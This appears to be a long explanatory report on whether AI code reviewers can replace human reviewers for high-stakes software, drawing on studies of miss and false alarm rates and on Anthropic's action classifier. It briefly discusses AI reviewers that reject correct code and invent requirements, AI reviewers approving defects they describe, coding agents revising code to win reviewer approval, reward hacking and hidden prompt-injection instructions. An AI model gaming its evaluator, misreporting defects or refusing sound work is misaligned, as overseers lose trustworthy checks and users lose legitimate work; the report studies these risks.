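# Whether AI reviewers can replace human reviewers in high-stakes software development

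## Code review, AI evaluators and what replacing a reviewer would mean

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program, usually before it enters the shared codebase. Many software companies and open-source projects practise some form of it. The reviewer used to be a colleague but can now be an AI reviewer, a system built on a large language model that reads a code change and reports defects or decides whether to approve it. Demand for such systems comes from the use of AI agents, language models that can edit files, run commands and keep going until a task is finished, because they produce code faster than people can read it. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that output per engineer at the AI company grew 200% in a year and that review became a bottleneck. Whether an AI reviewer can replace a human one where mistakes have serious consequences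 depends first on what the human reviewer contributed.

### The life of a change

Suppose an online shop has a bug in its refund function. When a customer returns one item from a discounted order, the function refunds the full list price. A developer or AI agent edits a dozen lines so that it refunds the price the customer paid for the item, then opens a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the codebase. The pull request shows the old and new lines together, with a short description of what the change does and why.

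Automated checks run next. The test suite is a collection of small programs that call the code with known inputs and compare the results with expected ones. One test might process the return of a $20 item bought for $15 and check that the refund is $15. Static analysers search the code for known bad patterns without running it. A merge gate is any check or approval required before a change enters the main codebase.

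A colleague then reads the change and may ask what happens if the customer paid with a gift card or returns the same item twice. The author answers or revises the code, and this repeats until the reviewer approves. The author then merges the change into the main codebase, and a later release puts it into the running shop, where it starts to pay out money.

*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) analysed the logs of about 9 million changes reviewed at Google from 2014 to 2016. The median change touched 24 lines and had one reviewer, and the median review took less than four hours from start to finish. Most changes received no comments beyond the approval.

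### The jobs that review does

Code review began only as a search for errors. In *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, Fagan described the method that IBM was using in 1976. A moderator, the designer, the programmer and a tester each studied the material alone, then met for no more than two hours at a time while one of them talked through every piece of logic. Fagan barred the group from discussing solutions because he believed a team works best with one objective. At the insurer Aetna, inspections of the design and code of a 4,439-statement program found 82% of all the errors discovered by the end of testing and six months of use. That figure is high, but it comes from one small program and leaves out any errors that nobody had found by then. Inspections also took a lot of time, with systems software requiring 90 to 100 person-hours.

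The lighter review that replaced it, in which one or two colleagues read a change on screen when they have time, finds fewer errors than its users expect. Bacchelli and Bird studied it at Microsoft in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013). Of 873 programmers surveyed, 44% ranked finding defects as their main reason for reviewing, but only 78 of the 570 review comments the researchers classified (14%) concerned defects. Most of those 78 pointed out small logic errors, such as a wrong condition, and five concerned security. At Google, Sadowski and colleagues surveyed 44 engineers about a change that had just gone through review, and two said the comments had found a bug.

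Neither study measured how many defects reviewers missed, so these counts do not show how well people catch errors. One comment that stops the shop from paying every refund twice may matter as much as a hundred about variable names. Review also helps before anyone reads the code, because authors take more care when they know a colleague will look at it, as Google points out in its guide to its own practice.

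Reviewers also keep code maintainable, which is a separate job from finding defects. The early employee who introduced code review at Google told Sadowski and colleagues that its main purpose was to force developers to write code that other developers could understand. At Microsoft, remarks on readability, unused code and better practice made up 29% of review comments, twice the share about defects.

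Code review also spreads knowledge. All but one of the Microsoft developers whom Bacchelli and Bird interviewed gave learning as a reason for it, and managers added that nobody should be able to change the code in secret. In the shop, a second engineer now knows how refunds work, which will matter if refunds fail while the engineer who wrote the code is on holiday.

Finally, approval puts a named person's authority behind the change. Google requires three approvals for a change, though one reviewer often gives them all. Another engineer confirms that the code does what the author claims and that others can understand it. An owner of that part of the codebase agrees that the change belongs there. Someone qualified in the programming language confirms that the code follows the company's conventions. For the refund fix, the owner would probably be an engineer on the payments team, who will have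 to answer for the change if the money goes to the wrong place.

Holding final accountability is a different kind of job from a reviewer's others, because no improvement in finding bugs would accomplish it. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that developers want AI to flag risky changes and take over routine checks, but not to hold final accountability.

### Four automated evaluators

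An evaluator is anything that scores work or decides whether it passes, including a human reviewer. People who argue about AI review tend to conflate four automated evaluators: the test suite, the AI reviewer, the AI judge and the classifier that approves an agent's individual actions. Each examines something different, so a good result for one is weak evidence about the others.

A test suite runs the code. It is inexpensive to run and its results are usually repeatable, but it covers only the cases that someone thought to write down. If nobody wrote a gift-card test, a refund function that mishandles gift cards will pass.

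An AI reviewer reads the change, and often the code around it, so it can in principle raise the gift-card case unprompted. Anthropic's product sends several agents over each pull request to look for logic errors, security holes and broken edge cases. It posts their findings as comments, which, according to Anthropic's documentation, neither approve nor block the change. After Anthropic began using the product on nearly all its own pull requests, the share that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, though this figure doesn't measure whether the comments were correct.

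An AI judge is a language model that scores outputs, either in a benchmark or as the reward in training. It may have no role in deciding whether a code change is merged. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 1,000 manually verified pull requests in which an AI judge checks whether an AI reviewer's comments cover the issues on a prepared list. Any errors the judge makes affect the reviewer's published score. Developers who use such a score as a training reward also risk reward hacking, in which a model scores well without achieving what the evaluator was meant to measure.

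The action classifier works earlier, while an agent is still working. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for the company's coding agent. Before the agent runs a risky command, a language model looks at the user's messages and the agent's actions so far, and decides whether the user authorised the command. Edits to files inside the project skip the classifier, since people can inspect them later. The classifier could therefore stop an agent from deleting the shop's order records, but it would not check an edit that introduced a wrong refund formula. Figures on how well such classifiers block dangerous commands don't measure how well any model reviews code.

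### Misses and false alarms

An evaluator that passes or flags changes can fail in two ways. Its miss rate is the share of defective changes that it passes. Its false alarm rate is the share of sound changes that it flags as defective. Here is an invented reviewer at work on 1,000 changes, 50 of them defective:

| | Defective | Sound | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35 | 95 | 130 |
| Passed | 15 | 855 | 870 |
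| All | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is 15 out of 50, or 30%, and the false alarm rate is 95 out of 950, or 10%. Sound changes outnumber defective ones nineteen to one, so even a 10% false alarm rate makes most of the warnings wrong. Only 35 of the 130 warnings (27%) are for defective changes. Developers who get that many false warnings may well stop reading them.

A single accuracy figure doesn't show how many defects a reviewer misses. If 50 of 1,000 changes are defective, someone who approves them all unread is right 95% of the time but has a miss rate of 100%. Rates also don't show how many defective changes get through. If a reviewer misses 15 of those 50 and agents triple the number of changes, 45 will get through at the same defect and miss rates.

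Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other, as happened with Anthropic's two-stage action classifier. The first stage, a fast filter tuned to block when in doubt, stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second stage to recheck the flagged actions cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. The miss rates are rough because the sample included only 52 dangerous actions.

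The right balance between false alarms and missed risks depends on how much harm each does. The web-hosting company Vercel uses a model to sort its pull requests by risk, and Vercel's *58 percent of prs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* explains that the company tuned it to prefer a mistaken "high" to a mistaken "low". A mistaken "low" lets risky code ship unread, which is worse than wasting a review on safe code.

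### Three strengths of "substitute"

In the mildest kind of substitution, an AI model reviews the code first and a person still decides whether to approve it. Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, tested two versions of this with ten participants at the Swedish company WirelessCar. In the first, the assistant opened with a summary and possible concerns, and in the second it answered only when asked. Participants generally preferred the summary first, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. The researchers had built the second version partly because earlier work suggested that highlighting some lines can lead reviewers to overlook others. A person still formally approves each change in this arrangement, but how much of a check that provides depends on whether they read the code or only the summary.

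Letting AI approve changes in some risk tiers goes further. A risk tier is a class of changes that need a set number of human approvals, which can be zero. The shop might let a model approve a new button colour but still require a payments engineer to approve changes to the refund function. Vercel uses a similar system, and so does Meta, which according to Houck automates review for selected changes of low to medium risk and sends riskier ones to people. This approach depends on sorting changes correctly, because a dangerous change placed in a low tier gets no human review.

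In the strongest version of replacement, AI approval is the only gate for every change, and no person is required at any point. Even committed advocates of replacement tend not to go that far. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus argues that human review has become redundant and that agents should take it over, but he still reserves human approval for high-risk changes, novel architecture choices and regulated code for which a named person must bear legal accountability. In practice, that is AI approval by risk tier, with a very large bottom tier. Evidence that would justify AI approval for routine changes would not by itself justify it for the refund function.

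### What makes a change high-stakes

A change is high-stakes if its failure would be costly, hard to reverse or dangerous to people. Any one of these is enough.

The size of the loss is the easiest to picture. A bug that pays every refund twice over a holiday weekend does far more damage than one that overpays a few customers by a dollar. Reversibility is easier to misjudge. The shop's engineers can revert the code in minutes, but that doesn't recover the money already paid out, restore deleted records or make a leaked password secret again. The revert rate, the share of merged changes that teams later undo, is therefore a poor measure of harm.

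Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes a severity scale that combines loss and reversibility. Overwriting a scratch file, which is easy to undo, rates 0. Deleting rows from a production database, one that serves real users, rates 7, and leaking a company's entire source code rates 10. None of these examples involves injury. Software that controls a car's brakes or a drug pump needs injury as a third criterion, because a failure there can kill someone even if the company loses little data or money.

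The length of a change is a poor guide to its stakes. More than a tenth of the changes in the Google study modified only one line, but one line can set the maximum refund or dose.

### Which human review to compare with

Anthropic made its action classifier the default for many users in August 2026, but still advises people to check high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its engineers had earlier written that the classifier was no drop-in replacement for "careful human review" of such infrastructure. Human review is not always careful, however. Anthropic says developers are stretched thin and many pull requests are only skimmed. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites March 2026 data that the firm Faros AI gathered from 22,000 developers, showing that the number of pull requests merged without review rose by 31.3% as teams moved from low to high use of AI.

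An AI reviewer that performs worse than Fagan's four inspectors might therefore still do better than the review a change would otherwise get, or it might do worse. A payments team may read every edit to the refund code closely while the same company approves changes to its help pages with little scrutiny, so an average over all pull requests doesn't show which kind of review is better for the refund code. It is more useful to compare AI review with the human review that a given class of change actually gets, and to ask which lets fewer costly defects through and who is accountable for the defects that are missed.

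## The argument for replacing human reviewers

In *The End of Code Review* (2026), Monperrus, a software engineering researcher at KTH in Stockholm, makes the strongest published case for taking people out of routine review. The position paper gathers existing evidence and reports no new experiments. Its argument depends on four stated premises and a fifth that he leaves unstated.

1. AI reviewers serve every goal of code review at least as well as people do.
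2. Human review of code written by agents gives little real assurance.
3. Human reviewers cannot keep up with the volume of code that agents produce.
4. For routine changes, human review now costs more than it is worth.
5. An AI reviewer stays accurate when the author is an agent working to get its code approved.

Premises 2, 3 and 4 are criticisms of human review. AI reviewers could still be worse even if all three are true, so the case for replacing human reviewers depends on premises 1 and 5.

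### Premise 1: AI reviewers serve every goal

Monperrus takes most of his goals for code review from Bacchelli and Bird's study of Microsoft: finding defects, enforcing style, passing on knowledge and keeping a team aware of how its code is changing. He adds security. His argument is easiest to accept for style, because simple programs that check layout and naming already enforce much of it.

Monperrus's main evidence on defects is SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. An agent gets a report and the codebase, and has to write a fix that passes the project's tests. An early model solved about 1.7% of the tasks, and Monperrus puts the best agents above 80%. That is a large improvement in writing code, but reviewing code is a different task. A SWE-bench agent is given a description of the bug, while someone reviewing the online shop's refund change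 doesn't know whether anything is wrong, and most needs to find the bugs that the tests miss. The benchmark also contains no sound changes that an agent could flag by mistake. It therefore measures neither a miss rate nor a false alarm rate.

He also cites two studies of automated review from 2022 and 2023. By his account, a model's comments in one study were at least as good as those of trained reviewers on a significant part of the test set, and the other study found that automated review detects the same categories of defect as people do. The second finding would not show that automated review catches as many defects, because a reviewer can detect some in every category and still miss most of them.

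In an earlier version of the paper, Monperrus listed a controlled comparison of agents and human reviewers as the first question for future research. He wrote that without one, claims that agents are better or worse rest on proxy evidence. In the June version, he cut the list but kept the claim that agents do at least as well as people on every goal.

He gives reasons to expect AI reviewers to be good. An agent can read the whole file, the test suite and the history of every function that a change touches, while a person often reads only the changed lines. It can also try a fix and rerun the tests, and it doesn't get tired. But finding out how many defects it misses requires measurement.

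Monperrus proposes that agents pass on knowledge by writing explanations and summaries when a change is merged. An engineer at the shop could then look up how refunds work, but a colleague who had reviewed the change would already know. He concedes that teams may lose informal conversation and suggests replacing it with pair programming and mentoring, which would use up some of the time saved. He names team awareness as a goal but never argues that agents serve it. His list also leaves out a benefit that Bacchelli and Bird found at Microsoft, where reviewers came up with alternative solutions.

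Monperrus also calls agent reviews "deterministic", meaning that the same change always gets the same verdict, but reviews by language models usually aren't. A model typically picks each word at random from a set of likely ones, so two runs on the same code can report different problems. An update to the model can also change the verdict. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a process at Anthropic in which several agents look for bugs in parallel and other agents vote on each finding, which is useful only if the voters can disagree. Monperrus himself recommends running several reviewers and requiring them to agree.

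Variation between an AI reviewer's runs can help catch defects. If the reviewer misses a certain defect in 30% of runs, and the runs err independently, three runs will all miss it only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). A fully deterministic reviewer that missed the defect once would miss it every time it ran on the same code.

### Premise 2: human review gives little assurance

Monperrus argues that agents write plausible code with subtle errors that a person reading the changed lines is unlikely to spot. He says reviewers approve this code because it looks right and the tests pass. He supports this with *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015), a two-page summary of a talk about review at Microsoft. The paper predates today's coding agents by years, so it can't show how people review code that agents write.

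Czerwonka and colleagues reported that only about 15% of review comments pointed to a possible defect, while at least half concerned long-term maintainability. *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, objects that the share of comments about defects doesn't show how many defects reviewers catch. The same objection applies to Bacchelli and Bird's similar count. The post estimates that with four comments per review, more than half of reviews would mention a defect. If such comments are randomly distributed, the figure is closer to 48% (1 − 0.85⁴), but the objection still holds.

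The same Microsoft summary has better evidence on when human review works. Programmers found only 33% of a reviewer's comments on their changes useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, but about 67% by the third time the reviewer had reviewed it. Comments were also less useful once a change touched 20 or more files. Human review would therefore be least useful when agents make large changes to code that nobody knows well, which is some support for Monperrus.

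Other researchers have looked at whether well-reviewed code has fewer defects after release. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) studied three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. They estimated that low coverage, where many changes go in without review, added as many as two post-release defects to a component, and that low participation, where reviewers engage little with the changes, added as many as five. But teams that review carefully may also test carefully, which could explain some of the difference. Monperrus made much the same point in the earlier version of his paper, and he dropped the McIntosh study from the June version.

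*Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Mockus, 2020) reanalyzes the original data and adds data from the Chrome browser. The estimated effect of review changed a great deal with the choice of variables, and statistical models that left out review fitted the data as well or better. Changes that drew no discussion tended to be in files with many earlier defects, and such files go on to have more defects anyway. This weakens the evidence that review prevents defects, but it doesn't show that review fails to prevent them. None of these studies measures how often human reviewers miss defects, which would require giving reviewers changes with known defects.

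More recent data do cover code written by agents. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company where AI came to write most of the code. The share of pull requests that drew a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half. Reviewers seem to have paid less attention to code in general, but no less to AI-written code than to other code. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size, those that the company had labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than the others and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging.

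In open-source projects, the trend depends on what counts as review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined public projects on GitHub. Among merged pull requests written by agents, the share with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written ones. But for 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who looked was the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' code therefore gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

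Premise 2 is also hard to reconcile with Monperrus's own conclusion that people should keep approving high-risk changes, including those that agents write. If human review of agents' code gives no real assurance, it gives none for high-risk changes either. If it does work when reviewers have time to read the code, then the problem is their workload.

### Premise 3: people cannot keep up

This premise has the best evidence. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026) reports that over one year, lines of code per human-merged change grew by 105.9% and changes per developer per month grew by 51%. It attributes more than 80% of the growth in changes to AI agents. If the two growth rates applied to the same changes, each developer would now be producing about three times as much code to review (2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, though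 the paper doesn't give the size of the drop, and in some large groups thousands of changes were waiting.

Those are simple counts from Meta's own records, in a paper that presents Meta's system for reviewing changes automatically. Adams and colleagues give no exact dates and release no data on individual changes. They don't draw Monperrus's conclusion, and write that they are not trying to replace code review broadly.

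He and colleagues studied a company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. The company gave the researchers its records of 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 and took no part in the analysis.

| | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
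| Median lines changed | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times. Based on these figures, the number of pull requests that a person looked at grew roughly 2.4 times, which was not enough to keep up with the total. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by routing work around human reviewers.

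AI's share of the growth is less certain. Developers started using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in each one's output with that of colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same month. They cautiously estimate that AI raised a developer's output to about 1.5 times its earlier level, while measured output doubled. The review figures show only trends at a single company that did not limit spending on AI tools, and the researchers regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

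The steepest rise is at Anthropic, which sells coding agents as well as using them. Anthropic (2026) reports that it merged an average of about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day by September. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), reproduces the company's chart, which shows about 17,000 a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on September 9. The 30,000 figure therefore looks like a peak, and comparing it with May's average exaggerates the growth. Over the same summer, Anthropic also adopted a new review system that replaced pull requests with change requests, which may differ in size. Still, 17,000 is almost seven times 2,500, and no company could hire reviewers that fast.

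### Practitioners who accept the volume problem and keep the reviewer

A team whose human reviewers can't read everything could still keep them by producing less code or choosing more carefully what they read. Entropic Thoughts cites a finding that reviewers catch roughly one defect every ten minutes in their first hour of the day, provided they read fewer than about 50 lines per ten minutes. That comes to about 300 lines a day. If developers produce more than this, the blog's author would be tempted to have people review only the most important 300 lines.

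Houck agrees that asking developers to review more won't work, since earlier research found that they would ideally spend only about 7% of their time on review. But he thinks development teams create much of the burden themselves. Researchers have long recommended small changes with clear explanations, yet in a 2016 survey of 911 Microsoft developers, only 26% said they always wrote a detailed description. He wants teams to fix such habits before turning to AI, and to keep human reviewers for questions of judgment.

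Osmani accepts that code now arrives faster than people can read it, and concludes that reviewing has become the most valuable skill in software. He thinks the amount of review a change needs depends on what happens if it breaks, how long the code will stay in use and how many people have to understand it. A developer working alone on a prototype can rely on tests, but a team that handles customers' money can't. He also cites figures from the analytics firm GitClear, in which daily AI users produced about four times as much code as non-users, but their real productivity was only about 12% higher than a year earlier.

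Osmani has since co-written Wang's account of code review at Anthropic, which goes further towards replacing human reviewers. The team that develops Claude Code, the company's coding agent, wants most pull requests to involve at most one person, who can be the author, as long as reverts and incidents do not rise. A person must always approve changes to some parts of the code.

Practitioners more widely have not reached a consensus. Agarwal and colleagues used language models to classify 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review, then built a theory of how AI affects it. They concluded that AI can make software better or worse depending on how a team organises review and how much expertise its members have. Their evidence is public writing, some of it by companies that sell review tools, so it is more useful for forming hypotheses than for testing them.

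### Premise 4: review costs more than it is worth

Monperrus lists three drawbacks of human review. It takes 10 to 15% of developers' working hours at large companies, delays changes and causes friction between colleagues. Czerwonka and colleagues reported a similar amount of time, about six hours a week, and a median wait of 24 hours for approval. Monperrus weighs the drawbacks against the benefit of catching defects that an AI reviewer would miss and a person would not. As AI reviewers improve, they miss fewer of these defects, while the drawbacks of human review stay the same. He believes the drawbacks already outweigh the benefit.

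He doesn't estimate what those remaining defects cost, and a few of them could cost more than all the rest combined. Suppose the online shop merges 10,000 changes a year and pays $50 to have a person read each one, or $500,000 in total. These reviewers catch 200 small bugs that the AI reviewer misses, each of which would have cost $500, and one that would have paid out $2 million in false refunds. Human review then prevents $2.1 million in losses a year, about four times its cost.

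The shop's managers could easily conclude the opposite. If they look at a sample of 1,000 changes, there is a 90% chance that it doesn't include the expensive bug. In that case, they will see about $10 of benefit per change against a cost of $50, and every number in their calculation will be correct. If such a bug can occur only in the refund code, which accounts for 500 of the 10,000 changes, having people read only those changes would cost $25,000 and still prevent the $2 million loss. Monperrus would be right about the other 9,500 changes.

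The two sources of field data also don't report how much damage the worst incident did. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise as human review declined, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging AI-written code. This supports Monperrus on ordinary bugs. The researchers take it as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss incidents and slower damage. Osmani, however, quotes figures from Faros AI in which incidents per pull request rose 242.7% as teams moved from low to high use of AI, though he notes that the firm sells to this market.

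### The changes that Monperrus leaves to people

Monperrus reserves human approval for high-risk, novel and regulated changes. In his conclusion, he also includes changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has been given.

Changes of that last kind are hard to recognise. Suppose the shop's finance team has agreed that refunds on gift-card purchases must go back to the card, but nobody has told the agent. The agent writes a function that pays cash, and an AI reviewer with the same instructions finds nothing wrong. Monperrus would bring in a person when the AI reviewer is uncertain or when a change crosses a set risk threshold, but he concedes that a language model may silently approve a change where an unsure person would speak up. He suggests using several reviewers and training them to abstain when uncertain, but reviewers working from the same incomplete instructions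 could all confidently approve the wrong change.

*Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review*, a reply by a developer with a pipeline much like the one Monperrus describes, makes this objection. His three agents check each change for correctness, conventions and security, and he agrees that they inspect code better than a tired person does. But he rejects the idea that people are needed only for exceptions. He argues that for any change that matters, someone has to decide what a correct result would be before agents can check it, and someone has to answer for the result afterwards.

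In *Human PR Review Is Next*, Martin (2026) says he no longer reads code. He writes the requirements himself, has different models review the code, and then tries the finished program as a user would. He admits that it isn't safe to stop reading code and that some bugs will ship, but he accepts those bugs because AI can now fix them quickly. That is reasonable for his example, a service that reports football scores, but less so for software that issues refunds, because a quick fix can't reverse refunds already paid.

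### Premise 5: the reviewer stays accurate when the author is working to pass

Monperrus discusses two related dangers. An attacker could hide instructions to the AI reviewer inside the code, and he says there is no complete defence against this. And if the same family of models writes and reviews the code, the reviewer may overlook the mistakes that the coding model tends to make. He does not discuss what happens when a coding agent, with no attacker involved, keeps revising its work until the reviewer approves.

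His proposed workflow makes this more likely, because agents find problems, fix them and rerun the checks with no person involved. This will often improve the code, but it also gives faulty code repeated chances to pass. If the reviewer misses a certain defect in 30% of runs and one approval is enough, an author agent that resubmits the same faulty refund function has a 66% chance of getting it approved within three attempts (1 − 0.7³). An agent that learns which wording or structure the reviewer tends to accept could do even better, so a miss rate measured on ordinary code may greatly understate the rate for code that an agent has revised to win approval.

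## How accurate AI reviewers are compared with people

The case for replacing human reviewers depends first on whether AI reviewers are accurate on ordinary work, and then on how they handle an agent that keeps revising its code to win approval. Few studies have compared people and AI on the same cases. Anthropic published one in August 2026, but it covered decisions about permission to run commands, not code review.

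### Approving dangerous commands

Without its action classifier, Claude Code asks the user to approve a risky command before running it. To see how well people make that decision, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured.

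The testers refused 143 times (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also gives the number that each caught and the other let through, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| All | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both approvals would have lowered the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%, because the testers stopped just six commands that the classifier allowed. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

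Code reviewers probably do better than this. A permission request is a brief interruption, one of dozens a day, and most are harmless. In normal use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it submits for larger tasks, and a pull request is more like a plan. The testers also had little to lose, since the code wasn't theirs. An engineer at the online shop might check more carefully before approving a command that would delete the shop's order records.

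Anthropic sells the product that did better in the published comparison, which covers only dangerous commands and so gives no false alarm rate for either the AI or the human reviewers. Data from real use also favor the classifier. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action at production level that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But a model graded the harm, and users had chosen which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

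### Defects that reviewers caught and defects that they missed

Studies of AI code review usually start from a list of known problems, and the result depends heavily on where the list comes from. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses comments that people made on real pull requests. The researchers kept the comments that a program could check. For each one, a language model wrote a test that failed on the original code and passed once the pull request's author had dealt with the comment. This left 234 comments on 184 pull requests.

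An AI reviewer then examined each pull request, and a separate coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 revised the code as the review suggested. If the test then passed, the AI reviewer had in effect raised the same point as the person. In March 2026, Claude Code raised 32.1% of the human reviewers' points, Devin 24.8%, the open-source PR-Agent 23.1% and OpenAI's Codex 20.1%. Together, the four tools covered 41.5% of the points.

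People score 100% on this benchmark only because their comments are the answer key. No second group of people reviewed the same pull requests, and such a group might also have raised only some of the same points. The tests are also strict, since 82% of them check the text of the code or its interfaces and not how it behaves. In one pull request, a developer had limited some database entries to 200 characters, and the human reviewer wanted a type of field with no such limit. Claude Code raised the same problem but failed the test because it suggested a limit of 400. On the 42 tests that run the code, three of the four tools each scored 38.1%.

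The AI reviewers also raised many points of their own. Claude Code averaged 7.3 comments per pull request, compared with the 1.3 human comments left after filtering. Zhang and colleagues checked 92 AI comments on six pull requests and judged 77 of them (84%) useful. A low score on this benchmark therefore mainly shows that AI reviewers look for different things than human reviewers do. The AI reviewers did best on functional errors and unusual inputs, and worst on design and documentation, which often depend on a project's conventions.

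A test on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, used the opposite kind of list, made up of bugs that human reviewers had missed. The Linux Foundation's *About Sashiko* describes an AI reviewer that reads every patch sent to the kernel's main mailing list. Its developers took the latest 1,000 kernel changes marked as fixing an earlier bug and checked whether Sashiko could find those bugs. Running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, it found 53.6% of them. Sashiko's documentation suggests that the tool is in some sense already better than human reviewers.

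But people necessarily score zero on this test, because it includes only bugs that needed a later fix, which means human reviewers had missed them. Suppose 1,000 kernel patches each contain a bug and human reviewers stop 700 of them. Sashiko would find about 161 of the 300 that they miss. If it also found 600 of the other 700, its total would be 761, which is more than the reviewers stopped. If it found only 200 of them, its total would be 361, about half of theirs. The Linux test results are consistent with both cases. Finding about half of the bugs that people miss is a good reason to run Sashiko alongside human reviewers, but the case for removing them depends on how well it finds the bugs that they catch. The test also includes no bug-free patches, so it can't measure how often Sashiko raises false alarms.

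Figures for human reviewers have similar gaps. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, in which 54% of reviews failed to identify bugs in changes that the reviewers approved. This figure doesn't measure the share of bugs missed, because a review counts as a failure even if the reviewer catches nine bugs in a change and misses only a tenth.

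### Code with known answers

Researchers can measure both missed bugs and false alarms if they start with code they know is right or wrong. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, collected a correct and a buggy version for each of more than 700 small programming exercises. They asked five models whether each version met its written requirement, without letting the models run the code.

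*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used more realistic material, 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the SWE-bench tests, but after running tougher tests and rechecking every label, the researchers classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. In November 2026, three Claude 5.5 models reviewed each patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The models could read the whole codebase and run code.

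The table shows some of the results. Those from Jin and Chen are for MBPP, the largest of their three sets of exercises.

| Study | Model and setting | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen | GPT-4o, verdict only | 3.7% | 35.9% |
| Jin and Chen | GPT-4o, verdict and explanation | 0% | 74.1% |
| Jin and Chen | Claude Sonnet 4.5, verdict only | 6.6% | 58.5% |
| Shen and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5, low effort | 67% | 6% |
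| Shen and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5, high effort | 45% | 6% |
| Shen and colleagues | Claude Haiku 5.5, medium effort | 64% | 20% |

On the small exercises, the models caught nearly all the bugs but also rejected much correct code, a tendency Jin and Chen call overcorrection. In almost half of the false rejections that came with a reason, the model claimed a logic error that wasn't there, and in another 14% it invented a requirement. Asking GPT-4o to explain its verdicts doubled its false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 changes were defective, a reviewer with Claude Sonnet 4.5's error rates would flag 47 of the defective changes and 556 of the 950 sound ones.

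On the Django patches, by contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected only two of the 35 correct patches but accepted almost half of the wrong ones, even at high effort. The models are newer, but the task also differs. A bug planted in a short function is easier to see than one that a test suite has already missed, and Shen and colleagues told the models to fail a patch only for a functional defect that mattered. If one incoming patch in six is wrong, as they estimate for Django, about one in eleven of the patches Opus accepts at medium effort would still be wrong.

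The 45% may overstate how often Opus misses real defects. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original bug report may not have required the behaviour that the tougher test checks. Only six patches clearly failed to do what the report asked, and Opus at high effort accepted one of them. That is about 17%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%. A language model sorted the patches into these groups. The study had no human reviewers for comparison, and two of its three authors work for a company that builds a review gate of this kind.

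Shen and colleagues also read what the models wrote when they accepted a wrong patch. Of 290 such reviews across all models and settings, 111 described the defect and approved the patch anyway. A person who reads the comments before deciding can still stop the bug, but it goes in if the AI reviewer's approval is enough to merge the patch. Studies that score only an AI reviewer's comments can therefore make it look safer as a replacement than it is.

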